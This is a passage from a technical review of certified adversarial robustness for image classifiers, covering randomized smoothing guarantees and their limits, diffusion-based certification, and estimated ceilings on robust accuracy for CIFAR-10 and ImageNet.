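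With two classes, this distance is also the radius that smoothing certifies. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, it is 0.23. At least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an image that the base classifier gets wrong, and no perturbation of the clean image smaller than 0.23 changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Both statements can hold because the first is about the base classifier near noisy copies and the second is about the smoothed classifier near the clean image. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy at this noise level is 5.54 away from the clean image.

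Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the upper bound. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error to each copy. For all five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they examined, the median distances were close to the bound. An attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the true medians may be somewhat further below the bound. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, but mainly because the network made fewer errors on noisy images.

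Under this bound, a classifier can't become much more robust unless its accuracy in noise improves. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and tested it with noise of σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the test images, it misclassified at least one noisy copy in a thousand. The bound implies that at least half of the noisy copies of each of those images lie within 0.31 of an error. Several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had defeated also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so Ford and colleagues recommend measuring it when testing new defences.

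### Why the clean image is an exception

The upper bound applies to a typical noisy copy, and the clean image at the centre of the cloud is not typical. Suppose the base classifier labels every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image "cat" and every other point "truck". With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside this ball, so σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) is again 0.23. Most noisy copies are close to the surface of the ball, and the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is about 0.17. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the bound.

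The smoothed classifier's true radius at the clean image is about 1.4, which is also much larger than its guarantee of 0.23. Almost all of the noise is nearly perpendicular to any given change, so a change of length 1.36 increases the noisy copies' typical distance from the clean image only from 5.54 to √(5.54² + 1.36²) = 5.71. At that point, half of the noisy copies fall outside the ball.

Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from clean images to the nearest error that their attack found. No theorem fixes how this distance relates to the error rate in noise, but for most test images it was close to the distance for a half-space with the same error rate. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from this pattern, with errors farther away than the half-space formula predicts.

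An adversarially trained MNIST network departed more sharply from the half-space prediction. It resisted small ℓ∞ changes to clean digits, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Errors can also be much closer than they would be if they filled a half-space. In one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were labelled "miniature poodle". If the images with that label filled a half-space, the nearest would be 0.246 away. An attack found one at 0.189, and another attack found an image with a different wrong label at only 0.024.

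### An example where the bounds meet

Suppose the generator is the identity, *g*(*z*) = *z*, so the images are standard normal vectors. The classifier again labels each image "cat" or "truck" by the sign of its first number. The limit on the median radius is then 0.674.

Now smooth this classifier with noise of any standard deviation σ. At an image *x* with first number *x*₁, the leading label has probability Φ(|*x*₁|/σ). The certified radius is

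$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(|x_1|/\sigma)\big)=|x_1|,$$

which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The median of |*x*₁| is 0.674, so the guarantee reaches the limit. The bounds agree at every other percentile too, because the share of images with a certified radius above η is 2Φ(−η), the largest share that the limit permits.

This requires exact probabilities. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies per image, the median certified radius would be about 0.66. With σ = 0.1 it would be only 0.38, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at that noise level.

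### The checkerboard again

The checkerboard gives opposite labels to neighbouring unit cubes. On the same images, with *d* = 100, its two labels are equally common, as they were for the half-space, so the limit on the median radius is still 0.674. But the checkerboard's actual median radius is at most 0.0069.

Smoothing does not change the label that the checkerboard assigns to any point. The labels alternate symmetrically about every whole number along each coordinate, so averaging over the noise shrinks the difference between the two labels' probabilities but leaves the boundaries where they were. With σ = 0.5, each coordinate multiplies this difference by at most 0.371, even at the centre of a cube, so after 100 coordinates it is less than 10⁻⁴³.

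| Base classifier | Limit on the median radius | Actual median radius | Certified median, σ = 0.5, exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Checkerboard | 0.674 | at most 0.0069 | below 10⁻⁴³ |

In practice, CERTIFY would abstain on nearly every image. Less noise would give a larger guarantee, but no choice of σ could raise the certified median above 0.0069, because the smoothed classifier assigns the same labels as the original.

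The size and direction of the boundary explain both failures. Under a standard normal distribution, the checkerboard's boundary has a size of about 100, compared with 0.40 for the half-space, so nearly every image is close to it. But equal areas of the boundary face in opposite directions, so when the noise moves, each label's gains and losses almost cancel, and neither label gains a lead that smoothing could certify.

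### Where the Gaussian comes from

In the half-space example, the distribution of the images and the noise around each image are Gaussians in the same space. For photographs, the two Gaussians are in different spaces. The CIFAR-10 limit by Fawzi and colleagues assumes a Gaussian over 100 latent numbers, whereas in smoothing the defender adds Gaussian noise to 3,072 pixel values. Smoothing therefore gives a distance between images directly, but the limit gives a latent distance, which has to be converted to an image distance with ω. With the identity generator, ω(*t*) = *t*, so the two distances are the same.

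The upper bound by Ford and colleagues combines the inequality behind the limit with the Gaussian noise used in smoothing. It needs neither a generator nor an assumption about photographs, because the distribution of the noise is known exactly. But it limits a classifier's robustness only on noisy copies of a photograph, and the classifier may be far more robust on the photograph itself.

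## How large can a smoothing guarantee be?

The formula for the certified ℓ2 radius does not include the number of pixels, but the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees shrinks as that number grows. For an image with *m* pixel values, an ℓ2 radius of *R* guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only *R*/√*m*. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.33/255, or a third of one brightness level, on a 224 × 224 photograph from ImageNet.

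An ℓ2 guarantee would need a radius of 6.1 to cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image got the same label, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation σ of about 1.6, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Dividing by √*m* gives the tightest possible conversion for Gaussian noise. The worst base classifier is a half-space, and its boundary may be perpendicular to the direction in which every pixel value rises by the same amount. Changing every value by *R*/√*m* then reaches the boundary exactly. A larger ℓ∞ guarantee needs a different kind of noise or more information about the base classifier.

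### Would another kind of noise help?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that a large family of these distributions cannot do much better than the Gaussian for ℓ∞ changes. They assume that the noise on each pixel value is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

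The proof uses a base classifier whose output depends only on the sum of the pixel values. It outputs "cat" if the noise raises the sum by less than a threshold *s*, and "truck" otherwise. The sum of *m* independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ√*m*, while an attacker who adds ε to every value raises the sum by ε*m*. The attacker's contribution grows faster with *m*, so an ε of around σ/√*m* is enough to change the smoothed classifier's output.

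To get an exact cap, we need to know how large *s* can be if the base classifier answers "cat" with probability *p*_A. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the tails of any distribution with a given variance, gives *s* ≤ σ√(*m*/(2(1 − *p*_A))). With two classes, the answer changes once ε*m* reaches *s*, so nobody can use *p*_A alone to certify an ℓ∞ radius above

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2m(1-p_A)}}.$$

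For σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and a CIFAR-10 image, this cap is 16.3/255. Gaussian noise already guarantees 5.4/255, so the theorem allows at most a threefold improvement.

Most of that room for improvement probably doesn't exist. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent noise values is nearly normal for any noise shape that stays fixed as *m* grows. The threshold *s* then approaches σ√*m* Φ⁻¹(*p*_A), and the cap approaches the Gaussian guarantee. Kumar and colleagues give this as the intuition behind their proof. For noise with a density proportional to exp(−(|*z*|/*b*)^*q*) and *q* ≥ 1, a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise, they prove a second cap that is sharper when *p*_A is close to 1. At *p*_A = 0.999, the second cap is 3.4 times the Gaussian guarantee, while the first is 7.2 times.

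Uniform noise allows only far smaller guarantees. If each noise value lies between −*b* and *b*, the noisy copies fill a cube. Moving the cube by ε along every axis leaves a fraction (1 − ε/2*b*)^*m* of it inside the original, and this falls below one half before ε reaches 2*b*/*m*. The base classifier could then give a different label everywhere outside the original cube, so the smoothed classifier's label can change even if *p*_A is 1. For σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ guarantee cannot exceed 0.14/255.

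These caps compare kinds of noise at the same *p*_A. A different shape of noise could still help if networks classified images more accurately under it, but in CIFAR-10 experiments Kumar and colleagues found that, at a fixed σ, the shape had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy.

### Any noise at all

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. They require noise for which, for every base classifier and every image, no ℓ∞ change of up to ε alters the answer if the leading label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than *M*.

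Such noise has to hide every permitted change. If a test on the noisy image could detect a particular change *v* better than the lead *M* allows, a base classifier that used this test would have a lead of more than *M* on the original image and give a different answer after the change. So the noise and its copy shifted by *v* must overlap enough to rule out such a test for every permitted *v*.

A change of ε in every pixel value, with any pattern of plus and minus signs, has an ℓ2 length of ε√*m*. To hide it, the noise must be spread over a comparable distance in that direction. Blum and colleagues find at least *m*/2 such changes at right angles to each other, and by Pythagoras's theorem the noise needed in each direction adds up. The average squared noise per pixel value must be at least

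$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 m}{800}\cdot\frac{1-M}{M^2}.$$

If the noise is also independent and identically distributed, its distribution must be heavy-tailed, so very large values are fairly common.

The growth with *m* is the important part of the result, since the constant is too small to rule out much for images the size of CIFAR-10's. For ε = 8/255 and *M* = 0.5, the theorem requires a typical noise value of at least 0.087, which a good classifier tolerates easily. Gaussian noise would need σ = 2.6 to give the same guarantee. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing by √*m* is almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞ changes, but at this image size their inequality alone would still allow noise 30 times smaller than the Gaussian noise needed.

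Both theorems cover only proofs that have to work for every base classifier, and a particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust. For the ball-shaped "cat" region in the previous section, the guarantee was 0.23 and the true ℓ2 radius was about 1.4. The true radius grows with the fourth root of *m*, the number of values in the image, so for a photograph with 150,528 values and the same σ and *p*_A it would be 3.6, while the guarantee would still be 0.23.

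### Measuring with a second kind of noise

The half-space and the ball have the same *p*_A, so a proof that distinguishes between them needs another measurement. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also estimates *q*_A, the probability that the base classifier gives the same label to copies of the image with a second kind of noise.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.6. The worst base classifier is then a half-space whose boundary is 0.13 from the image. Suppose also that the second kind of noise consists of the vectors from the first kind that are shorter than the median. In high dimensions these are only slightly shorter than the rest, so the half-space would still misclassify about 40% of the noisy copies. If the real base classifier gets all of them right, it can't be that half-space, and the certified radius can be larger.

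Li and colleagues find the new radius by searching for the base classifier that is worst for the defender among those that fit both measurements. This optimisation covers infinitely many classifiers, but it is equivalent to a problem with only two unknown numbers, which a binary search can find. If the probabilities are exact, the second measurement can increase the radius but cannot reduce it, because it removes candidates from the search.

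In theory the increase can be very large. Li and colleagues assume that the base classifier makes no errors on a fixed share of the shortest Gaussian noise vectors, which is roughly what the ball classifier does. They also replace the Gaussian with noise of the same root-mean-square length whose length varies much more. For large enough images, they prove a certified ℓ2 radius of at least

$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt m.$$

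Dividing by √*m* gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which doesn't shrink as images get larger. This is compatible with the theorem by Blum and colleagues because this radius is guaranteed only for base classifiers that satisfy the assumption. The change of noise is also needed, since Li and colleagues prove that without it no certification method could reach a radius proportional to √*m* under the same assumption.

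Sampling removes most of the benefit, because no finite number of noisy copies can show that the base classifier makes no errors, and the growth with √*m* fades quickly once the proof allows for a few undetected ones. The experiments used 1,000 test images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with 100,000 noisy copies per image split equally between the two kinds of noise. For networks trained in the standard way on noisy images, certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues add that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the strongest training methods does about as well or slightly better.

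Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, examine how much extra measurements could improve the guarantee. They separate the noise that defines the smoothed classifier from the noise used to study the base classifier. The second noise affects only the proof, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

The main example uses uniform noise in a ball around the image and a base classifier that is wrong only inside a cone whose tip is at the image. As the cone narrows to nothing, the smoothed classifier becomes perfectly robust. In high dimensions, however, a small shift of the ball moves most of its volume outside the original ball. A certificate based on one kind of noise must count the base classifier as wrong everywhere outside the original ball, so the probability it can guarantee for the right label falls towards zero.

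If a certificate of this kind is the best possible for a classifier, the share of correct answers must fall as the ball gets slightly larger. Ettedgui and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with three networks and found that the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The certificates for those images are therefore too cautious, and a better proof could give a stronger guarantee for the same classifier, though the test doesn't show how much stronger.

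They also prove that using enough kinds of noise can bring the guarantee as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The proof divides image space into small cubes and measures the base classifier on each one. Cutting every axis of a CIFAR-10 image once gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cubes. Two measurements would be enough if the boundary were known in advance to be a cone with its tip at the image, but nobody knows the shape of a real network's boundary. The earlier theorems therefore do not rule out larger guarantees, but a practical certificate still has to be built.

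### Removing the noise before classifying

So far the larger guarantees have come from better proofs. A better base classifier also increases the guarantee, since the radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) rises with its accuracy on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses two networks as the base classifier. The first removes the noise from each copy, and the second is an ordinary classifier for clean images.

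Diffusion models are well suited to the denoising role. In training, they learn to estimate clean images from versions with Gaussian noise of many strengths. Smoothing adds the same kind of noise, so the model needs only the noise level σ as an additional input. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), combining a diffusion model and a classifier that others had already trained. They denoise each noisy copy in one step, rather than the many steps used to generate an image, which matters because each certificate needs thousands of copies. DiffSmooth (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model has denoised the image.

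*Dual Randomized Smoothing* remeasured the system by Carlini and colleagues and found a certified accuracy of 57.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with the 43% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019. On ImageNet the figure rose from 49% to 64.4%. Not all of the improvement is due to the diffusion model, because the classifiers are also larger and newer, and the one for CIFAR-10 benefited from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs.

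### A diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model that accepts a class label as an input can classify images by itself. We add noise to the image, ask the model to restore it on the assumption that it shows a cat, and measure the error. We then do the same for every other class and choose the one with the smallest error. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, study this method, with the score for class *y*

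$$s_y(x)=-\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb E\,\big\|h(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon,\,y)-x\big\|_2^2.$$

Here *h* is the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image, ε is now a vector of standard normal numbers, and the *T* noise levels σ_*t* have weights *w_t*. Up to a constant and a scaling factor, the sum is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to *x* given class *y*. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem turns the scores into class probabilities proportional to exp(*s_y*).

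These probabilities can't change abruptly. When we expand the square, the model's output appears only in averages over Gaussian noise, and such averages are smooth if the output stays within a fixed range. Chen and colleagues derive the Lipschitz constant

$$L=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\Big)\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A lead of *p*_A − *p*_B therefore certifies a radius of (*p*_A − *p*_B)/(2*L*). Since the lead is at most 1, the radius is at most 1/(2*L*), which is 0.39 for the weights and noise levels in the paper. The average certified radius was 0.156, which corresponds to an average lead of 0.4.

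The proof must assume that the probabilities change as fast as possible all the way from the image to the altered image. Ordinary smoothing avoids this assumption by using the transformation Φ⁻¹, so Chen and colleagues also use the diffusion classifier as the base classifier in randomised smoothing.

For randomised smoothing, the classifier must classify noisy images, while the original version compares each restored image with a clean one. In the better variant, the model first estimates the clean image from the noisy copy. It then adds more noise to the copy and checks, for each class, how well it can recover that first estimate. At σ = 0.25, the classifier labelled 91.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Its certified accuracy was 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. Because the test used only 512 images, each figure has a margin of error of about 3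 to 4 percentage points.

Certifying one small image took 100 million runs of the diffusion model, because each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies, and each copy required runs at 1,000 noise levels for each of ten classes. The paper's figure is a billion, apparently because of a multiplication error. With 100 noise levels instead of 1,000, certified accuracy at 0.75 was 50.8%. Using the same noise for every class makes the comparison between classes much less erratic, so as few as eight noise levels can be enough to classify an image.

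For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues reduced the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels and quickly eliminated most of the 1,000 classes before comparing the rest carefully. With 1,000 noisy copies per image, certified accuracy was 38.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 32.8% at a radius of 1. These numbers aren't comparable with results on full-size photographs, where a change of the same ℓ2 length spreads over twelve times as many pixel values.

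### Choosing the noise for each image

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) chooses σ separately for each image, to soften the trade-off between large radii and accuracy at small ones. An attacker could alter the image to change the choice of σ, so the method smooths that choice as well.

One smoothed network selects σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that selection stays the same. A second classifier, smoothed with the selected σ, certifies a radius for its label. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system, because the Lipschitz argument from the previous section needs σ to be constant only within the certified ball. The error probabilities of the two steps add up, so each step gets half of the permitted 0.1%.

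The tables compare this with the system by Carlini and colleagues at fixed noise levels. Every certificate used 10,000 noisy copies, and each of the dual method's two steps needs its own set.

| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
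| Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

| ImageNet | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At most of these radii, at least one fixed noise level beats the dual method. However, the dual method does reasonably well at all of them with a single classifier, while the fixed-noise classifier that does best at radius 0.5 certifies nothing at the largest radii. The comparison slightly favours the dual method, because only its classifier had extra training for the task.

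The CIFAR-10 percentages are consistent with the full test set of 10,000 images. The ImageNet percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 images. If so, each has a margin of error of about 4 points. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on one consumer graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Preparing the ImageNet system took much more computation, because finding the best σ for every training image took about 42 hours on 128 cards.

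Other measurements of similar systems differ by more than sampling error. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, also combined a diffusion model with a large transformer classifier at σ = 0.5 and used 10,000 noisy copies per image. It reported a certified accuracy of 51.6% at a radius of 0.5 on 2,048 ImageNet images, 13 points below the figure in the table. Results from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods that are a few points apart.

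On CIFAR-10, these results give respectable ℓ∞ guarantees only for very small changes. The 70.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. This compares well with the 65.08% at 2/255 that Melis and colleagues obtained with a verifier, although their guarantee is not subject to sampling error. The usual budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, where the best system in the table certifies about 9% of images.

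### Certificates in a single pass

Several groups have tried to avoid the thousands of runs that each certificate needs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* does so by weakening the guarantee to an average over future images. For at most 5% of them, the system approves an answer that an attacker has changed.

The system adds noise to an image once and approves the answer if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the full smoothing certificate on between 200 and 500 unlabelled images and counts how often the quick test would approve an image that the certificate rejects. Because an attacker can make such approvals more common, the permitted share on clean images has to be lower than 5%. For changes of length *r* it is

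$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-r/\sigma\big).$$

With σ = 0.5, this is 1.6% at *r* = 0.25 and 0.41% at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0.75 it is 0.08%, less than one image in 500. The calibration set is too small to support any approvals at that radius, so this version of the method certifies nothing there.

At *r* = 0.25 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 41.7% with the quick test and 53.6% with full smoothing. At 0.5 the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. The quick test used 51 runs instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were needed to choose the label. Its 5% rate of false approvals is an average, so a rare class may have a much higher rate. LipNeXt, a 2026 network whose certificate involves no random sampling, certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14. It needs only a single run and gives an ordinary guarantee for each image. Full smoothing of the ResNet-50 reached 56.1% at that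 radius.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) reports far higher numbers. On CIFAR-10, it gives a certified accuracy of 81.1% at a radius of 0.5 for a network trained without noisy images, and takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. The method runs the network once, approximates it by a linear function near the image, and calculates how noise would affect the class scores. It then draws 100,000 samples from a simple distribution fitted to that calculation.

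These figures are not guarantees in the sense used here. The confidence bound allows for error in the 100,000 samples, but those samples come from the approximation, not the network. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires the network to give the same label to at least 84% of noisy copies. The same paper reports that ordinary smoothing, which runs the network itself on noisy copies, is certifiably correct on only 8.4% of images at radius 0 and 0.8% at radius 0.5 when a network of this kind is trained without noise. So for most of the images counted in the 81.1%, the approximation must have greatly overestimated *p*_A.

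The paper's comparison also lists UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise, with 78.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.9% on ImageNet at the same radius. If the noise is stronger on some pixels than others, the certified region is an ellipsoid. Its ℓ2 radius is the length of its shortest half-axis, and any other summary of its size would make the guarantee look larger than those in the tables above.

### What happens if the generative model is poor?

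Generative models are used for both upper and lower bounds, but an inaccurate model affects the two differently. In denoised smoothing, the diffusion model is part of the base classifier, and the smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, so an inaccurate diffusion model can lower certified accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificates. For example, if the diffusion model turned every noisy image into the same picture of a frog, the smoothed classifier would always answer "frog". A certificate that its answer never changes would be true, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%. A less extreme fault lowers *p*_A for some images, which then receive a smaller radius or none.

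The same applies to the Lipschitz bound by Chen and colleagues, which requires only that the model's outputs stay between 0 and 1. A model that estimates probabilities badly will misclassify images, but the bound will still hold. This protection depends on measuring *p*_A by running the deployed system on real noise, and it is lost if *p*_A instead comes from a calculation that may be wrong.

When we apply the limit by Fawzi and colleagues to photographs, its validity depends on how closely the generator matches them. Suppose that a generator for CIFAR-10 produced the right pictures at a tenth of the right contrast. All distances between generated images would be a tenth as large, and so would the modulus of continuity ω, so a limit of 3 would become 0.3. That limit would be correct for the generated images, but the distances between real photographs would not have changed, and a classifier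 could have robustness far above 0.3 on them. The Wasserstein term *W* would correct for this, but it would be large for such a generator.

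## How close are the best image classifiers to the estimated ceilings?

Three other estimates of the highest possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 don't rely on a smooth generator. The first comes from measuring how much the classes overlap, and is at most 67.49% for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. The second comes from searching for images that are too close together, and is 100% on the training images for changes of 8/255. The third is extrapolated from trained networks, and is about 90% on new images for changes of 8/255. The first and third estimates can't both be right, because allowing larger changes can only lower the best possible accuracy.

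### Blurring the classes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive their bound from the Bayes error. A robust classifier must give an image's label to everything within ε of it, and the neighbourhoods of images from different classes can overlap even where the classes do not. Zhang and Sun model this by replacing each image with a random point from its neighbourhood, and they prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error.

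Suppose each image is a single number, with cats spread evenly from −1 to 0 and trucks from 0 to 1, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.1. The Bayes error is zero. After blurring, the classes overlap between −0.1 and 0.1, and the Bayes error is 2.5%. But a classifier with its boundary at 0 isn't robust anywhere in that strip, so Zhang and Sun count none of the strip's images towards robust accuracy. The strip contains 10% of the images, so the ceiling is 90%, which is exactly the best possible robust accuracy in this example.

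In general, let *q*(*x*) be the density of the blurred images and *q*(*k*|*x*) the probability that a blurred image at *x* has label *k*. The ceiling is

$$1-\int_{S}q(x)\,dx-\int_{\text{outside }S}\big(1-\max_k q(k|x)\big)\,q(x)\,dx,$$

where *S* plays the part of the strip. To find *S*, Zhang and Sun give every blurred point its most likely label, blur the result a second time, and take the points where more than one label is then possible.

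On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents whose densities are known, the formula gave a ceiling of 85.72% for ℓ∞ changes of 0.15. A network trained to be provably robust reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%.

Nobody knows the densities for photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated them for CIFAR-10 with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training image in a class and adds up the bumps to get the density of that class. They gave all ten classes the same total probability. The estimated robust error was 32.51%, which implies a ceiling of 67.49% on robust accuracy. The ordinary Bayes error, taken from a separate method, was only about 5%. Certified accuracy had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so certified training seemed to be nearing a limit set by the images.

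### Testing the 67.49%

The CIFAR-10 ceiling applies to ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. Such a change has an ℓ2 length of at most (2/255) × √3072 = 0.435, so an ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers it. A certified accuracy above 67.49% at that radius would contradict the ceiling.

The diffusion classifier by Chen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 70.7% at a radius of 0.5, measured on 512 images. If its true certified accuracy were 67.49%, a random sample of that size would still give 70.7% or more about 6% of the time. But the test requires a radius of only 0.435, where linear interpolation between the published 82.2% at 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5 gives about 74%. If the true accuracy there were 67.49%, only about one sample in 700 would give a result that high. The interpolated value is probably too low, since certified accuracy falls faster at larger radii.

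The ℓ∞ guarantee by Melis and colleagues, 65.08% at 2/255, is below the ceiling and doesn't conflict with it.

The accuracy of existing classifiers under attack makes the ceiling very hard to defend. The ceiling is presented as a limit on certified accuracy, but the argument for it applies to the robust accuracy of every classifier, whether or not anyone can prove that accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classifies 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly when AutoAttack may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. If the ceiling were right, around 600 of those 7,371 images would have an adversarial perturbation of at most 2/255 that AutoAttack missed, even though it was allowed changes four times as large. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image has no adversarial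 perturbation, but it would be extraordinary for AutoAttack to miss so many. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an accuracy of 76.14% under AutoAttack at 2/255, even with a one-step training method that uses little compute.

Only the ceiling depends on an estimated distribution of images, so if a classifier's certified robustness exceeds the ceiling, the ceiling is too low. There are two likely reasons.

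The formula itself can give a ceiling that is too low. Suppose that each image is a single number, with all cats at −0.11 and all trucks at 0.11, and that changes of up to 0.1 are allowed. A classifier with its boundary at 0 has a robust accuracy of 100%. Blurring spreads the cats evenly from −0.21 to −0.01 and the trucks from 0.01 to 0.21. After the second blurring, both labels are possible between −0.09 and 0.09, and 40% of the blurred images lie in that strip. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 60%. The error arises because the formula requires robustness around images that the blurring has already moved, instead of around the originals.

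The other is the density estimate, which depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Scott's rule, a common default, multiplies the spread of the data by *n*^(−1/(*m*+4)) for *n* images with *m* values each. For the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class, this factor is 0.997. Each bump would be almost as wide as the whole class, so the estimate would lose nearly all the detail that distinguishes the classes. Very narrow bumps would leave the space between the training images empty, and the classes would not overlap.

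*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), by the same two researchers, applies the formula to a weaker requirement, under which a small share of the changes within the permitted size may alter the answer. It proves that the best classifier under this requirement returns the most common label in the neighbourhood of an image, much as a smoothed classifier does. The ceiling rises as the permitted share grows.

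### Images that are too close together

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating densities by computing the limit for a finite dataset. An attacker can move each image anywhere within a ball of radius ε around it. If the balls around a cat and a dog overlap, the attacker can turn both images into the same picture.

A conflict hypergraph records all such overlaps. Its points are the images, and a hyperedge joins any group of images from different classes whose balls have a point in common. The classifier may choose its answers at random, so let *q*ᵥ be the probability that it labels image *v* correctly under the worst possible attack. At a point that several balls share, the probabilities of the different labels can't add up to more than 1. For a dataset of *n* images, the best robust accuracy is therefore

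$$\max_{q\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_v q_v\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

Each single image also counts as a hyperedge, which keeps *q*ᵥ at or below 1. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Dai and colleagues show how to turn any solution into a classifier, so the limit is exact for the dataset.

Suppose images of a cat, a dog and a frog are all the same distance apart, and ε = 1. Any two of the balls of radius ε centred on these images overlap if the distance is at most 2, but all three share a point only if it is at most √3 ≈ 1.73.

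| Distance between images | Balls that overlap | Best accuracy, random answers allowed | Best accuracy, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 | Each pair, but not all three | 50% | 33% |
| 1.7 | All three | 33% | 33% |

At a distance of 1.9, the classifier can answer "cat" or "dog" with equal probability wherever the cat and dog balls overlap, and do the same for the other pairs. Every image then has a 50% chance of being classified correctly, whereas a classifier with fixed answers can protect only one of the three. At a distance of 1.7, the attacker can turn all three images into the same picture, so random answers no longer help.

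To find the hyperedges, Dai and colleagues used the distances between images to calculate the radius of the smallest ball that contains each group. The full problem is too large for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so they left out the larger groups. This removes constraints, which can only raise the result, so it is still a valid ceiling. They also calculated an accuracy that at least one deterministic classifier can reach, and at small perturbation sizes it nearly equals the ceiling. At an ℓ2 size of 3, they found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the ceiling.

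### A ceiling of 100%

On the CIFAR-10 training images, the lowest possible error under attack is 0 at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2, because no two images with different labels are close enough to force a mistake. The lowest possible error is also 0 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since a change of that size has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

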